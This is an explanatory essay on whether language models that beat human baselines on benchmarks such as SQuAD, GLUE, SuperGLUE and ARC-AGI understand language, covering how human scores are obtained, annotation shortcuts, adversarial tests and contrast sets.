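# Do Language Models That Outscore Humans on Benchmarks Understand Language? Common Sense as the Test Case

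## What does it mean for a machine to beat people on a language test?

Natural language understanding (NLU) is the branch of language processing that tests whether a system grasps what a text states and implies. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule, so that different systems can take the same test. Since January 2018, computer models have scored higher than people on one benchmark after another.

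A machine beats people on a language test when it scores higher than the human baseline, which is the score of a sample of people, usually paid online workers, who answered questions from the same test. Everyone agrees that this has happened many times, but not on what it shows. For years, the critics' favourite reply was that the same models lacked common sense and failed questions any adult can answer. That reply is weaker now that the top score on a leading text test of everyday reasoning has passed the human baseline, which happened in 2026, though that baseline came from a small sample. Models still trail people by a wide margin on some tests with pictures.

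### How a model gets a score

The systems are language models. LIMSWiki's *Large language model* describes the large ones as programs, typically neural networks, that have learned from a vast amount of text. Most of that learning is pretraining. The training procedure hides a word, the model gives a probability to every candidate, and the procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the hidden word more probable next time. In the GPT family, the hidden word is always the next one. Google's BERT (2018) and Microsoft's later DeBERTa instead fill gaps inside sentences. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence about a new store beside a new mall, with "store" and "mall" blanked out. Nobody has to label the text because the hidden words are the correct answers.

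A model that fills gaps doesn't yet answer test questions. Around 2019 the usual remedy was fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training on labelled examples of one task. To get a starting score for their benchmark, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, took a fresh copy of BERT for each of eight tasks and trained each copy separately, on as few as 250 examples for one task and about 100,000 for another. So "BERT's score" was really the average of eight specialised copies. (Today's chatbots mostly skip this step and work from instructions typed in with the question.)

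Models are scored on a test set whose answers the organisers keep secret. For the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a reading test, Stanford University keeps the questions secret too, so developers submit their models and Stanford runs them. SuperGLUE's organisers release the questions, and each team uploads its predictions, at most twice a day and six times a month. Without a limit, a team could gradually work out the hidden answers by trial and error. The results go on a leaderboard, a public ranking that also lists the human baseline.

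### Three items

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Wang and colleagues print an item in which a news sentence reports the death from lung cancer of Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve. The candidate conclusion is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." Many readers know this is true (a fall from a horse paralysed him in 1995), but nothing in the sentence supports it, so the right answer is that it does not follow. The item tests whether a reader can separate what the text supports from what they already believe.

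In reading comprehension, the system gets a passage and a question about it. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) opens with a passage on weather and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" The answer must be a continuous stretch of words from the passage. A reader might first find the phrase "under gravity" in the description of falling precipitation, then work out that "under" introduces a cause here and not a location, and answer "gravity". SQuAD has two scoring rules. Exact match gives credit only for the answer in the key. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the system's words that are in the key and the share of the key's words that the system found. The answer "under gravity" scores zero on exact match but 0.67 on F1, because half of its words are in the key and it includes the whole key.

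Pronoun resolution is the task of working out whom or what a pronoun refers to. In another SuperGLUE item, Mark told Pete many lies about himself, and Pete put them in his book. The next sentence reads "He should have been more truthful." The test-taker must decide whether "he" is Pete. The correct answer is no, because the person at fault for a lie is the one who told it, and Pete only passed the lies on. Reaching that answer takes some knowledge about lying, since grammar allows "he" to be Pete, and Pete is the nearer name.

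### The crossings, 2018 to 2021

Stanford University's leaderboard gives the dates when models passed the human score on SQuAD. Microsoft gives the date for GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation, a set of nine tasks), where its own model MT-DNN passed the human score, and *DeBERTa* (2020) gives the date for SuperGLUE.

| Benchmark and measure | Released | Human baseline | First score above it | Date |
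|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | 2016 | 82.3 | 82.7 | 3 January 2018 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 2016 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 26 September 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 2018 | 89.45 | 89.47 | 20 March 2019 |
| GLUE, average of nine tasks | 2018 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 6 June 2019 |
| SuperGLUE, average of eight tasks | 2019 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 29 December 2020 |

The first machine win over people got the most attention and was the narrowest. Microsoft's system narrowly beat the human exact-match score on 3 January 2018, and Alibaba's did so two days later. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported Alibaba's statement that no machine had outdone a person at this before. On F1, the more forgiving measure, people still led Microsoft's system by 2.7 points, and they stayed ahead of every system until September.

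That June, SQuAD's creators released a harder version. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) wrote that systems at the human level on exact match were "still far from true language understanding". Every question in the original test had an answer in the passage, so a model could pick the text that looked most related to the question without checking that it was the answer. The new version added more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, each written to look answerable. The best system they tried scored 66.3 on F1, against 89.5 for people. A program that declined to answer every question would have scored 48.9, so the system was closer to that than to the humans. Models closed the 23-point gap with humans in under ten months.

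The GLUE benchmark became saturated in a little over a year. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum, or so far above the human baseline, that it no longer separates them. The average score on GLUE was 70.0 at launch. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance at 87.1 to find out how much room for improvement was left. The best model scored 83.9 as of 24 May 2019, and the remaining gap closed thirteen days later.

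Wang and colleagues designed the replacement, SuperGLUE, to last. They received about thirty proposals through an open call and rejected tasks that BERT already did well or that people could not do without long training. At launch, the best model averaged 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people. They expected the gaps to be "challenging to close", and no model beat the human score for about nineteen months. Sources disagree about which model did so first. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, credits Google, with 90.2 on 5 January 2021, but *DeBERTa* dates a score of 89.9 by a single Microsoft model to the week before. By 6 January, an ensemble of DeBERTa models had scored 90.3.

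Passing the human average did not mean passing people on every task, as AI Index (2021) pointed out. In the results that *DeBERTa* reports, people still outscored the 90.3 system on five of the eight tasks. The model's overall lead came largely from a reading test named MultiRC, where it was about nine points ahead. Averaged over the other seven tasks, people lead 93.1 to 92.3. Two of the five tasks on which people led depend on everyday knowledge, the pronoun task and one on cause and effect, and people scored 100 on both. The model led on a third task with common sense in its full name, ReCoRD. Microsoft wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration.

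### The move to exams

After SuperGLUE, developers increasingly reported scores on tests that resemble school and university exams. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. SuperGLUE's makers had wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, and had ruled out anything that needed specialist knowledge, which an exam in chemistry or law requires. Passing such an exam shows that a model has specialist knowledge most people lack, but doesn't show whether it also has the everyday knowledge that people share.

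The exams have been saturating too. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the score of each year's best model as a percentage of a human baseline. By early 2026, the best models had met or passed that baseline on SuperGLUE and MMLU, and had reached or come close to it on the hardest portion of GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten answer options per question, the top fifteen models all scored above 87%, within about four points of one another.

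Other comparisons in the same survey are much closer or favor people. On a test of reading very long documents, human experts with a fifteen-minute limit got 53.7% and the best model got 57.7%. At operating a computer through its screen, models were still behind people, though within six points. And although models have passed people on graduate science questions, the best model could tell the time from a picture of a clock face only 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people.

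### Why common sense became the test case

Common sense, as researchers in artificial intelligence use the term, is the everyday knowledge of objects, people, time and cause that adults are expected to have, together with the ability to apply it to a new situation. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, puts the level at roughly what a seven-year-old knows about the world. A pen that rolls off a table will land on the floor. If a friend was too ill to come to Susan's birthday party, and on the day all five of Susan's friends turned up, then the ill friend got better. (That one is a SuperGLUE item. The story never mentions a recovery.)

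Samuel Bowman, who worked on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, gives another example in his 2020 talk *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?* He compares "I ate pizza with olives" with "I ate pizza with some friends." The first implies that the speaker ate olives, but nobody would conclude from the second that the speaker ate friends. The sentences have the same grammatical structure, so a reader has to know what people eat to tell them apart. Google's T5 scored ten points below people on the set of diagnostic sentence pairs that includes this example, at a time when it had nearly matched their score on SuperGLUE as a whole.

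The idea that language depends on this sort of knowledge is about as old as the field. In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program that people could instruct by telling it things. He argued that the program would have to draw the obvious consequences of what it heard and what it already knew, and he said a program that could do this had common sense. Around the same time Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, thought the requirement might be impossible to meet. His example was "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know that a box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a machine the endless supply of such facts. In 1972 Terry Winograd offered a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" advocated violence. To work out who "they" are, a reader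 needs some idea of why councils refuse permits. Similar sentences later became a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge.

Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus restated the case in 2015, using evidence from translation software of the time. German uses one verb for "working" when it means labouring, as an electrician does, and another when it means functioning, as a telephone does. The software got both right, apparently because "electrician" and the verb for labouring often appear near each other in German text. When Davis and Marcus put a few more words between the noun and the verb, the software swapped the two German verbs.

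There were two reasons to make common sense the test. If nobody can understand ordinary text without it, then a system that lacks it doesn't understand language, whatever its score. And since people seldom write down what everyone knows, common sense should be especially hard to learn from text alone. The early results were consistent with this. When Nangia and Bowman compared models with people in May 2019, the gap was small on most of GLUE, but people led by 30.8 points on the pronoun task.

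The argument's weak spot is its assumption that the right answer requires the knowledge a person would use to reach it. In the electrician example, the translation software got the right verb for the short sentences, presumably without any idea of what an electrician is. Failing a test of common sense is therefore better evidence than passing one, at least until somebody has ruled out ways to pass without common sense.

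### Three things "understanding" can mean

People who argue about whether models understand language often use "understand" in different senses. There are at least three, and the example of Susan's party is enough to distinguish them.

In the behavioural sense, a system understands the story if it reliably gives right answers about it, even when someone rewords the question or changes the story so that only four friends arrive. Benchmark scores are direct but incomplete evidence of this, since a score covers one fixed set of questions. Microsoft had a similar reservation about DeBERTa, concerning what the model would do on tasks it had not trained for.

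In the representational sense, a system understands if it represents the situation internally: five friends, one of them ill, and a change in that friend's state by the day of the party. A system could in principle answer every question on a given test without such a representation, by matching patterns of words. Rajpurkar and colleagues' complaint that models picked the most related-looking text was partly about this possibility, because it concerned how the models reached their answers as well as how many were right. To determine whether a model understands in this sense, researchers have to look inside it as well as at its output.

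In the referential sense, a system understands language if its words are about things in the world, so that "sick" has some connection to sickness and not only to other words. Susan is fictional, so the system doesn't need a connection to her. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether text alone can provide that connection to the world. A system could perfectly track five tokens, one of which changes state, without any link from the tokens to people or illness. A higher benchmark score is therefore almost irrelevant to understanding in this sense. Someone who cites DeBERTa's score of 90.3 and someone who replies that DeBERTa has never encountered a sick person can both be right, because the first is talking about behaviour and the second about reference.

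## How is the human score obtained, and is the comparison fair?

DeBERTa's 90.3 on SuperGLUE counted as beating people because the human score was 89.8. That score was based on results from several research teams, who hired different people, paid them at different rates and combined their answers in different ways. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, went back to the original papers on SuperGLUE and SQuAD to find out what each team had done. They concluded that there was no good evidence of superhuman language understanding, but conceded that there was none against it either, since no one had yet run the comparison under fair conditions.

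### Who took the test

Most of the people tested were crowdworkers, who do short jobs for pay through a website. Wang and colleagues recruited theirs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them an average of $23.75 an hour. Workers first practised on up to 30 examples, checking each answer against the key. Those who did at least as well as the median then moved on to the real questions. Five of them answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human answer.

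For the other four of the eight tasks, Wang and colleagues reused human scores from earlier papers, and conditions varied much more. ReCoRD, in which the reader fills in a missing name in a news story, used 2,257 Mechanical Turk workers paid about $3.60 an hour. Four native speakers answered all of MultiRC for undisclosed pay. In WiC (Word in Context), people judged whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. They were not dictionary-makers and had no definitions to consult. They scored between 79 and 82, and the average, 80, became the human score.

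The next table compares the human scores with the best score any of the five leading systems had reached when Tedeschi and colleagues wrote. It includes two diagnostic sets, which SuperGLUE excludes from its average.

| Task | People | Best system | Items people answered | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 |
| CommitmentBank (what a speaker holds to be true) | 95.8 | 98.6 | 100 of 250 | $23.75 |
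| COPA (cause and effect) | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100 of 500 | $23.75 |
| MultiRC (reading, several right answers) | 81.8 | 89.6 | all 166 | not given |
| ReCoRD (missing names in news) | 91.7 | 96.4 | all 10,000 | $3.60 |
| RTE (textual entailment) | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 | $17.00 |
| WiC (word senses) | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 | not given |
| Winograd schemas (pronouns) | 100.0 | 98.6 | all 146 | $23.75 |
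| Broad diagnostic set | 76.6 | 72.9 | 100 of 1,104 | $23.75 |
| Gender-bias diagnostic set | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100 of 356 | $23.75 |

Systems outscored humans on six of the ten tasks. The "best system" column combines scores from several models, which favors the systems, but the top model on the leaderboard, VEGA v2, outscored humans on the same six by itself.

One of the six is close to worthless, though. The score on the gender-bias set measures how often a system gives the same answer after someone swaps "he" for "she". Wang and colleagues warned that a system can get a perfect score by giving the same answer to everything, and their simplest baseline, which always guessed the most common answer, scored 100. VEGA v2 also scored 100, but it got −0.4 on the broad diagnostic set, where zero is chance. Without the gender-bias set, machines are ahead on five of the eight main tasks. In January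 2021, people still led DeBERTa on five of the eight.

People kept a very small lead on the two tasks that most directly test common sense, COPA and the Winograd schemas. (A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to.) The best system got three of the 500 COPA questions and two of the 146 Winograd questions wrong.

Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that poor pay partly explains the weak human scores on ReCoRD and perhaps MultiRC. They may be right, but nobody reran those tasks at $23.75 an hour, so this is a guess about motivation, and we can't say how many points it accounts for.

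### What a hundred questions can settle

The systems answered all 3,245 BoolQ questions, but the people answered only 100, so the human score depends heavily on which 100 were chosen. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* randomly chosen questions, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.89 and *n* = 100, the margin is about 6 points. The human score on the whole test could therefore plausibly lie between 83 and 95, a range that includes the best system's 92.4. The system's own margin is under one point because it answered so many more questions. People would have had to answer about 325 questions to reduce the human margin to 3.4 points, the gap between the two scores.

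CommitmentBank has the same weakness, since its human score comes from 100 questions and the gap is 2.8 points. The gaps on ReCoRD and MultiRC are larger, and they can't be due to chance in which questions were sampled, because people answered the full tests.

The calculation also weakens the evidence for a human lead on COPA. People got 100 out of 100, but a group whose long-run accuracy is 97% has about a one in twenty chance of doing that. The best system, which scored 99.4%, may well be as good as people at the task.

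### Five heads are better than one

On most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score measures the majority answer of several workers. Suppose five workers each answer a two-way question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All five will be right 32.8% of the time, exactly four 41.0% and exactly three 20.5%. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time, 14 points more than any one worker.

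This matters a lot for the pronoun task. Nangia and Bowman cite a 2015 measurement by David Bender, who found that crowdworkers averaged 92.1% on the public Winograd schemas. If five such workers voted, again with independent mistakes, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. Voting alone would therefore bring ordinary workers, who each miss about one schema in thirteen, close to the perfect human score on SuperGLUE. Bender used different schemas, so the comparison is loose, but the best system's score of 98.6 is just below that of the five-worker vote and well above that of his average worker. By 2023, then, five screened people voting together probably still beat the best system on this test of common sense, but a typical person working alone probably no longer did.

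Voting helps less when people make the same mistakes, and it doesn't help at all when most of them disagree with the answer key. Tedeschi and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. One item pairs "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" with "A dedicated line." In the answer key, "line" has the same sense in both, but 14 of the 25 people thought the senses differed. The majority answer matched the key on three of the six items. Six items are too few to estimate how often most people would disagree with the key across WiC.

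To get the human score for SQuAD's first version, its creators collected at least three answers to each question, treated one as the human's attempt and graded it against the others. They asked workers for the shortest stretch of text that answered the question, advised them to finish five questions in two minutes, and paid $9 an hour. The resulting score of 82.3, which Microsoft's system narrowly beat in January 2018, measured how often one hurried worker picked exactly the same words as another. Tedeschi and colleagues think this method probably underestimates people, and SQuAD 2.0 switched to a majority vote.

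### Twenty examples against 364,000

Nangia and Bowman had tried to avoid this mix of methods by using one procedure to measure human performance on all nine GLUE tasks. For each task, workers first completed 20 practice examples. Five workers then answered each of up to 500 test questions, and the majority vote decided the human answer. Nangia and Bowman deliberately let workers move on to the test questions with a practice score of only 65%. They called the resulting score of 87.1 a conservative estimate and expected better-trained people to beat it.

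The results on one task show why. The test-taker decides whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. BERT's accuracy was almost nine points higher than the workers', but it had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write short instructions that matched the labels, which suggests that part of the task was learning what the dataset's creators happened to count as a duplicate. When they retrained BERT on only 1,000 pairs, its accuracy fell from 89.3 to 77.8, below the workers' 80.4.

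They also rescored both people and BERT on only the questions where all five workers agreed. The human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. This selection favours people to some extent, because questions on which five people agree tend to be questions they get right. But many of the discarded questions were probably unclear rather than simply hard, and BERT had probably learned from its large training set how such questions were usually labelled. If they had simply been hard, BERT's score should have risen about as much as the human average.

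Some labels are wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues found a BoolQ question asking whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The labeled answer is "true," though the passage calls shower gel an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. In a MultiRC item about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked incorrect. In another MultiRC item, the labeled answer is that the psychologist Albert Bandura won an award in both 2007 and 2002, though the passage mentions 2002 only as the year of a survey. A careful reader loses points on all of these items, while a system can sometimes gain them by learning patterns in the training data that no human test-taker would notice.

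MultiRC also accounted for most of DeBERTa's lead over people, so faults in its answer key matter more than faults in most others, though it is hard to tell how much more. Tedeschi and colleagues looked only at tasks with suspiciously low human scores, and they collected examples without estimating an error rate. A few of their complaints are debatable. For example, they object to the key accepting that a redback spider's bite can kill, but the passage reports no deaths since an antivenom was introduced in 1956, which suggests there were some before.

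### Which human?

"Human level" can mean the level of an average person, a trained annotator, a panel or an expert, and one machine score can fall above some of these and below others. On GLUE's grammar task, where the test-taker judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, the gap between model and human depended on which people were tested. The best model of May 2019 scored 65.4. That was one point below the majority vote of Nangia and Bowman's briefly trained crowdworkers, who scored 66.4, and about six points below the majority vote of five doctoral students in linguistics, who scored 71.3 in an earlier study.

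Human scores differ most when a panel gets credit for a question if any member solves it. In ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. *H-ARC* (2024) reported an average human score of 64.2% on the first version's public evaluation puzzles, with three attempts per puzzle, but 98.8% of those puzzles were solved by at least one participant.

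The leaderboard for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, lists people at 100%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 members of the public and kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it in whole or in part within two attempts. The 100% therefore results from how the puzzles were chosen, and does not mean that any one person solved them all. A group can also meet this condition easily. If ten people each have an even chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will solve it 99% of the time.

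Individuals did much worse. Across all candidate puzzles, participants solved 62% of those they attempted, and Chollet and colleagues also give figures of 66% and 75%, depending on how they aggregate the attempts. A forum post titled *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that even these figures overstate the average person's performance, because they include an easier set of practice puzzles. It estimates from a chart that about 4.8 out of every nine or ten people solved each puzzle in the set used to rank AI systems, or 53% at most. An update to the post reports a score of 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think, which is above all these averages but below the official human score.

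ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, uses the 100% figure to show that ordinary people can solve every puzzle without special training. That is a reasonable purpose, and the two-person rule is decent evidence for the claim. But the figure is misleading on a leaderboard next to a single system's score, because readers will naturally assume it is what one person scores.

### Baselines can flatter people too

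Most of Tedeschi and colleagues' complaints are about ways the comparison put people at a disadvantage, but several of the same procedures help people. Under majority voting, every error the machine makes counts against it, while a worker's error is discarded if three others answer correctly. Wang and colleagues screened out workers who scored below the median in a practice round, so their human score excludes roughly the bottom half. CommitmentBank contains only items on which the original annotators had largely agreed, which removes the questions that people find most confusing.

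The choice of tasks also favoured people, because Wang and colleagues had rejected tasks that BERT already did well on. On one of these, which asks whether two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. On another, BERT was better than people at predicting how distressed readers felt about news stories. Rejecting such tasks was a sensible way to build a test with room for improvement, but it partly accounts for the 18-point human lead at SuperGLUE's launch. That lead therefore doesn't measure the gap between people and machines on language in general.

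Some errors push the human score of 89.8 up and others push it down, so we can't correct it. A system first passed that score in December 2020, by a tenth of a point, which is almost no evidence of which side was better. It is more defensible to conclude from the later results that specialised systems roughly matched panels of briefly trained, paid workers on short English questions. That is still remarkable for software, and it would probably put the systems above many individual workers. But it is little evidence of how the systems compare with experts, or of how either side would perform outside the test.

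### What a good human baseline needs

To fix the faults they found, Tedeschi and colleagues propose that benchmark makers train the people who take the test properly and pay them enough to care. They also want benchmark makers to report who these people were and how many answered each question, and to publish every individual answer so that others can recompute the score by vote or by average.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. It cites a 2025 paper by K. Wei and colleagues on the problem of developers calling a model "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. Under the standard, a report should describe the human sample and how the testers recruited it, give the human results, and explain how the human test differed from the AI's and how the testers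 elicited the human performance. A report with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. These are rules for disclosure, so a poor baseline can satisfy them if the report describes it honestly.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose testing a large, demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. They would then report what percentage of those people the system outperforms, with an estimate of the uncertainty. Researchers would therefore not need to choose a single human score for the comparison. A system at the 60th percentile, for example, is better than a typical adult and worse than a strong one.

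Human baselines in 2026 papers vary in quality. *AffToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about emotions in videos, reports a human score of 88.8%, based on five graduate students with backgrounds in computer science and related work. Each answered 50 questions, with one answer per question. The margin of error on that score is about 4 points, which doesn't account for how five graduate students may differ from the public. *PsycheMME* (2026), which also tests social understanding in videos, had five annotators answer the same 300 questions and published each one's score. All five scored between 84.3% and 86.7%, which at least shows that the baseline doesn't depend on one unusual person.

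Some other recent benchmarks handle parts of the comparison well. *RAIL* (2026), a test of listening, scored the models on the same 640 items that its 24 participants heard, which avoids the mismatch that Tedeschi and colleagues found in most of SuperGLUE. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports separate results for high-school students, doctoral students and engineers, with twelve people in each group. For research tasks, *TasteVal* (2026) uses the best attempt by any of at least two specialists as the human score, a deliberately high bar that it openly labels as expert. Other benchmarks have few human participants or none. *VISTA* (2026) describes a games benchmark whose human results come from two computer science students. Among tests of everyday reasoning, SimpleBench bases its human score on nine participants, and BrainBench has no human baseline.

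The most thorough recent effort to measure human performance is ARC Prize's own, for the third version of its test, which consists of small games without instructions. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco, received about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved, and got the same information as the AI systems. ARC Prize published 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing the 25 public games. It also began measuring efficiency against the median player on each level instead of the second-best, after finding that one lucky run could set the standard for everyone. It still describes the test as 100% solvable by humans because each game was beaten by at least two people. In the published recordings, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

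## Can a model score highly without doing what the test asks?

Yes, and the two main ways are shortcuts and contamination. A shortcut is a pattern in the test data that lets a model find the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Shortcuts are probably the bigger problem for scores from 2018 to 2021, because the systems that outscored humans in those years had trained on labelled examples from the same source as the test and could learn the question-writers' habits.

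### How half a question can give away the answer

Stanford's SNLI, a large textual entailment dataset, began with photo captions. Crowdworkers saw a caption, called the premise, and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely false. MultiNLI (MNLI) used the same method on a wider range of texts and is one of the nine tasks in GLUE.

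*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers who wrote sentences to go with captions repeatedly used the same strategies. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the worker wrote a true sentence by making the count vaguer ("There are at least three people on a loading dock"), a possibly true one by adding a motive (she sells the sticks to help provide for her family), and a false one by adding "not". Researchers call the patterns these habits leave annotation artifacts. Some may have come from the instructions, whose sample answer described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors". Both words became strong signs of a true sentence.

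To find out how much these habits give away, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. The program learns how strongly each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, goes with each label, then adds up the evidence. One way to measure the strength of a single word is

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ],

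which is zero when the word and the label are unrelated. Suppose a third of all hypotheses are false, but 80% of those containing "nobody" are. The ratio inside the brackets is then 2.4, and a program that answers "false" whenever it sees "nobody" will usually be right.

The classifier got 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI's main test set. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3% and 35.4%. Since guessing gets about a third of the items right, a score of 67% is what you would expect if the classifier could answer half the SNLI items from cues and guessed on the rest. The same calculation for MNLI gives about 31%.

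To check whether the leading systems used these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test into "easy" items, which the classifier that never saw the premise got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers took this gap as a sign that the systems relied heavily on cues, which is probably right. But a system that used only the classifier's cues would have scored close to zero on the hard items, so the best system must also have used the premise or some subtler cue.

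### Three tests that took the shortcut away

A better check is to build items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Jia and Liang (2017) did this for SQuAD in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, six months before a machine first beat the human exact-match score. Their program changed the names and numbers in a question, combined it with an invented answer to make a statement, and added the statement to the end of the passage. Crowdworkers then fixed the grammar. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the passage is John Elway. The added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." Although this sentence is irrelevant to the question, a leading system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

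Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The human score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but this version of the test tried up to five added sentences per question and counted the worst result, so a single slip could lower the score. With one added sentence picked at random, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines a different shortcut. In MNLI's training data, when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the hypothesis usually follows from the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it, so a model that followed the rule would be right on about nine in ten of these examples. They built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) with 30,000 items, half of which break the rule or one of two narrower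 versions of it.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| The premise contains all the words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| The premise contains the words in an unbroken run | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| The premise contains the hypothesis as a complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

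BERT scored 84% on MNLI after fine-tuning. On HANS it was almost always right when the hypothesis followed and usually wrong when it didn't. It got 0% on items that simply swap subject and object, such as whether "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor." A rerun in *UNMASK* (2026) gives much the same picture: 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS, and 9.5% on the word-overlap items where the rule fails. (Chance on HANS is 50%.)

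The fault was mostly in the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to MNLI's training set, enlarging it by about 8%, BERT did very well on HANS. Some, but not all, of the improvement carried over to kinds of sentences they had left out of the added examples.

Scores fell furthest on a test of arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the test-taker picks the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, had concluded from early experiments that no one could solve it by looking only at the words.

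In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested whether BERT could choose which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. They were surprised when its best run scored 77%, against about 80% for untrained people. They found that the word "not" helped predict the answer. It appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of items, and in those items, picking that assumption was right 61% of the time. Many weaker cues also helped predict the answer. When BERT saw only the two assumptions, without the claim or reason, its best run still scored 71%.

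Niven and Kao then balanced the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim reversed, so that Google *is* a harmful monopoly and the assumption that had been wrong became right. Every word that had been a cue to the right answer now appeared equally often with the wrong one. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, which is chance. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is hard to dispute for these particular runs, but the result is weaker evidence about what BERT could have learned, since the training set had only 1,210 examples and the cue was the easiest thing in it to learn.

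### Contrast sets

Niven and Kao's twins worked because one small change reversed the answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned that idea into a general method. Experts, usually the dataset's creators, edit a test item slightly so that the right answer changes but most of the wording, and so most of the cues, stays the same. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model counts as consistent only if it answers every item in the set correctly.

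One of their pairs has the same structure as Bowman's pizza with olives and pizza with friends:

- They demanded talks with local US commanders.
- They demanded talks with great urgency.

"With" belongs to "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second. A program that analyses grammar has to attach the phrase to the right word, and only the meaning of the phrase distinguishes the two cases. The program that Gardner and colleagues tested got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones right, but it got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its successes on the two versions had been independent, that figure would have been about 30%. It got exactly one right in roughly three quarters of pairs, which is what a fixed preference for one of the two words would produce.

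Model scores fell by 5 to 26 points on all ten datasets. On BoolQ, the yes/no task in SuperGLUE, RoBERTa's score dropped from 86.1% to 71.1%, and the model got every item right in 59% of the sets. Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the datasets, answering items their teammates had edited, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

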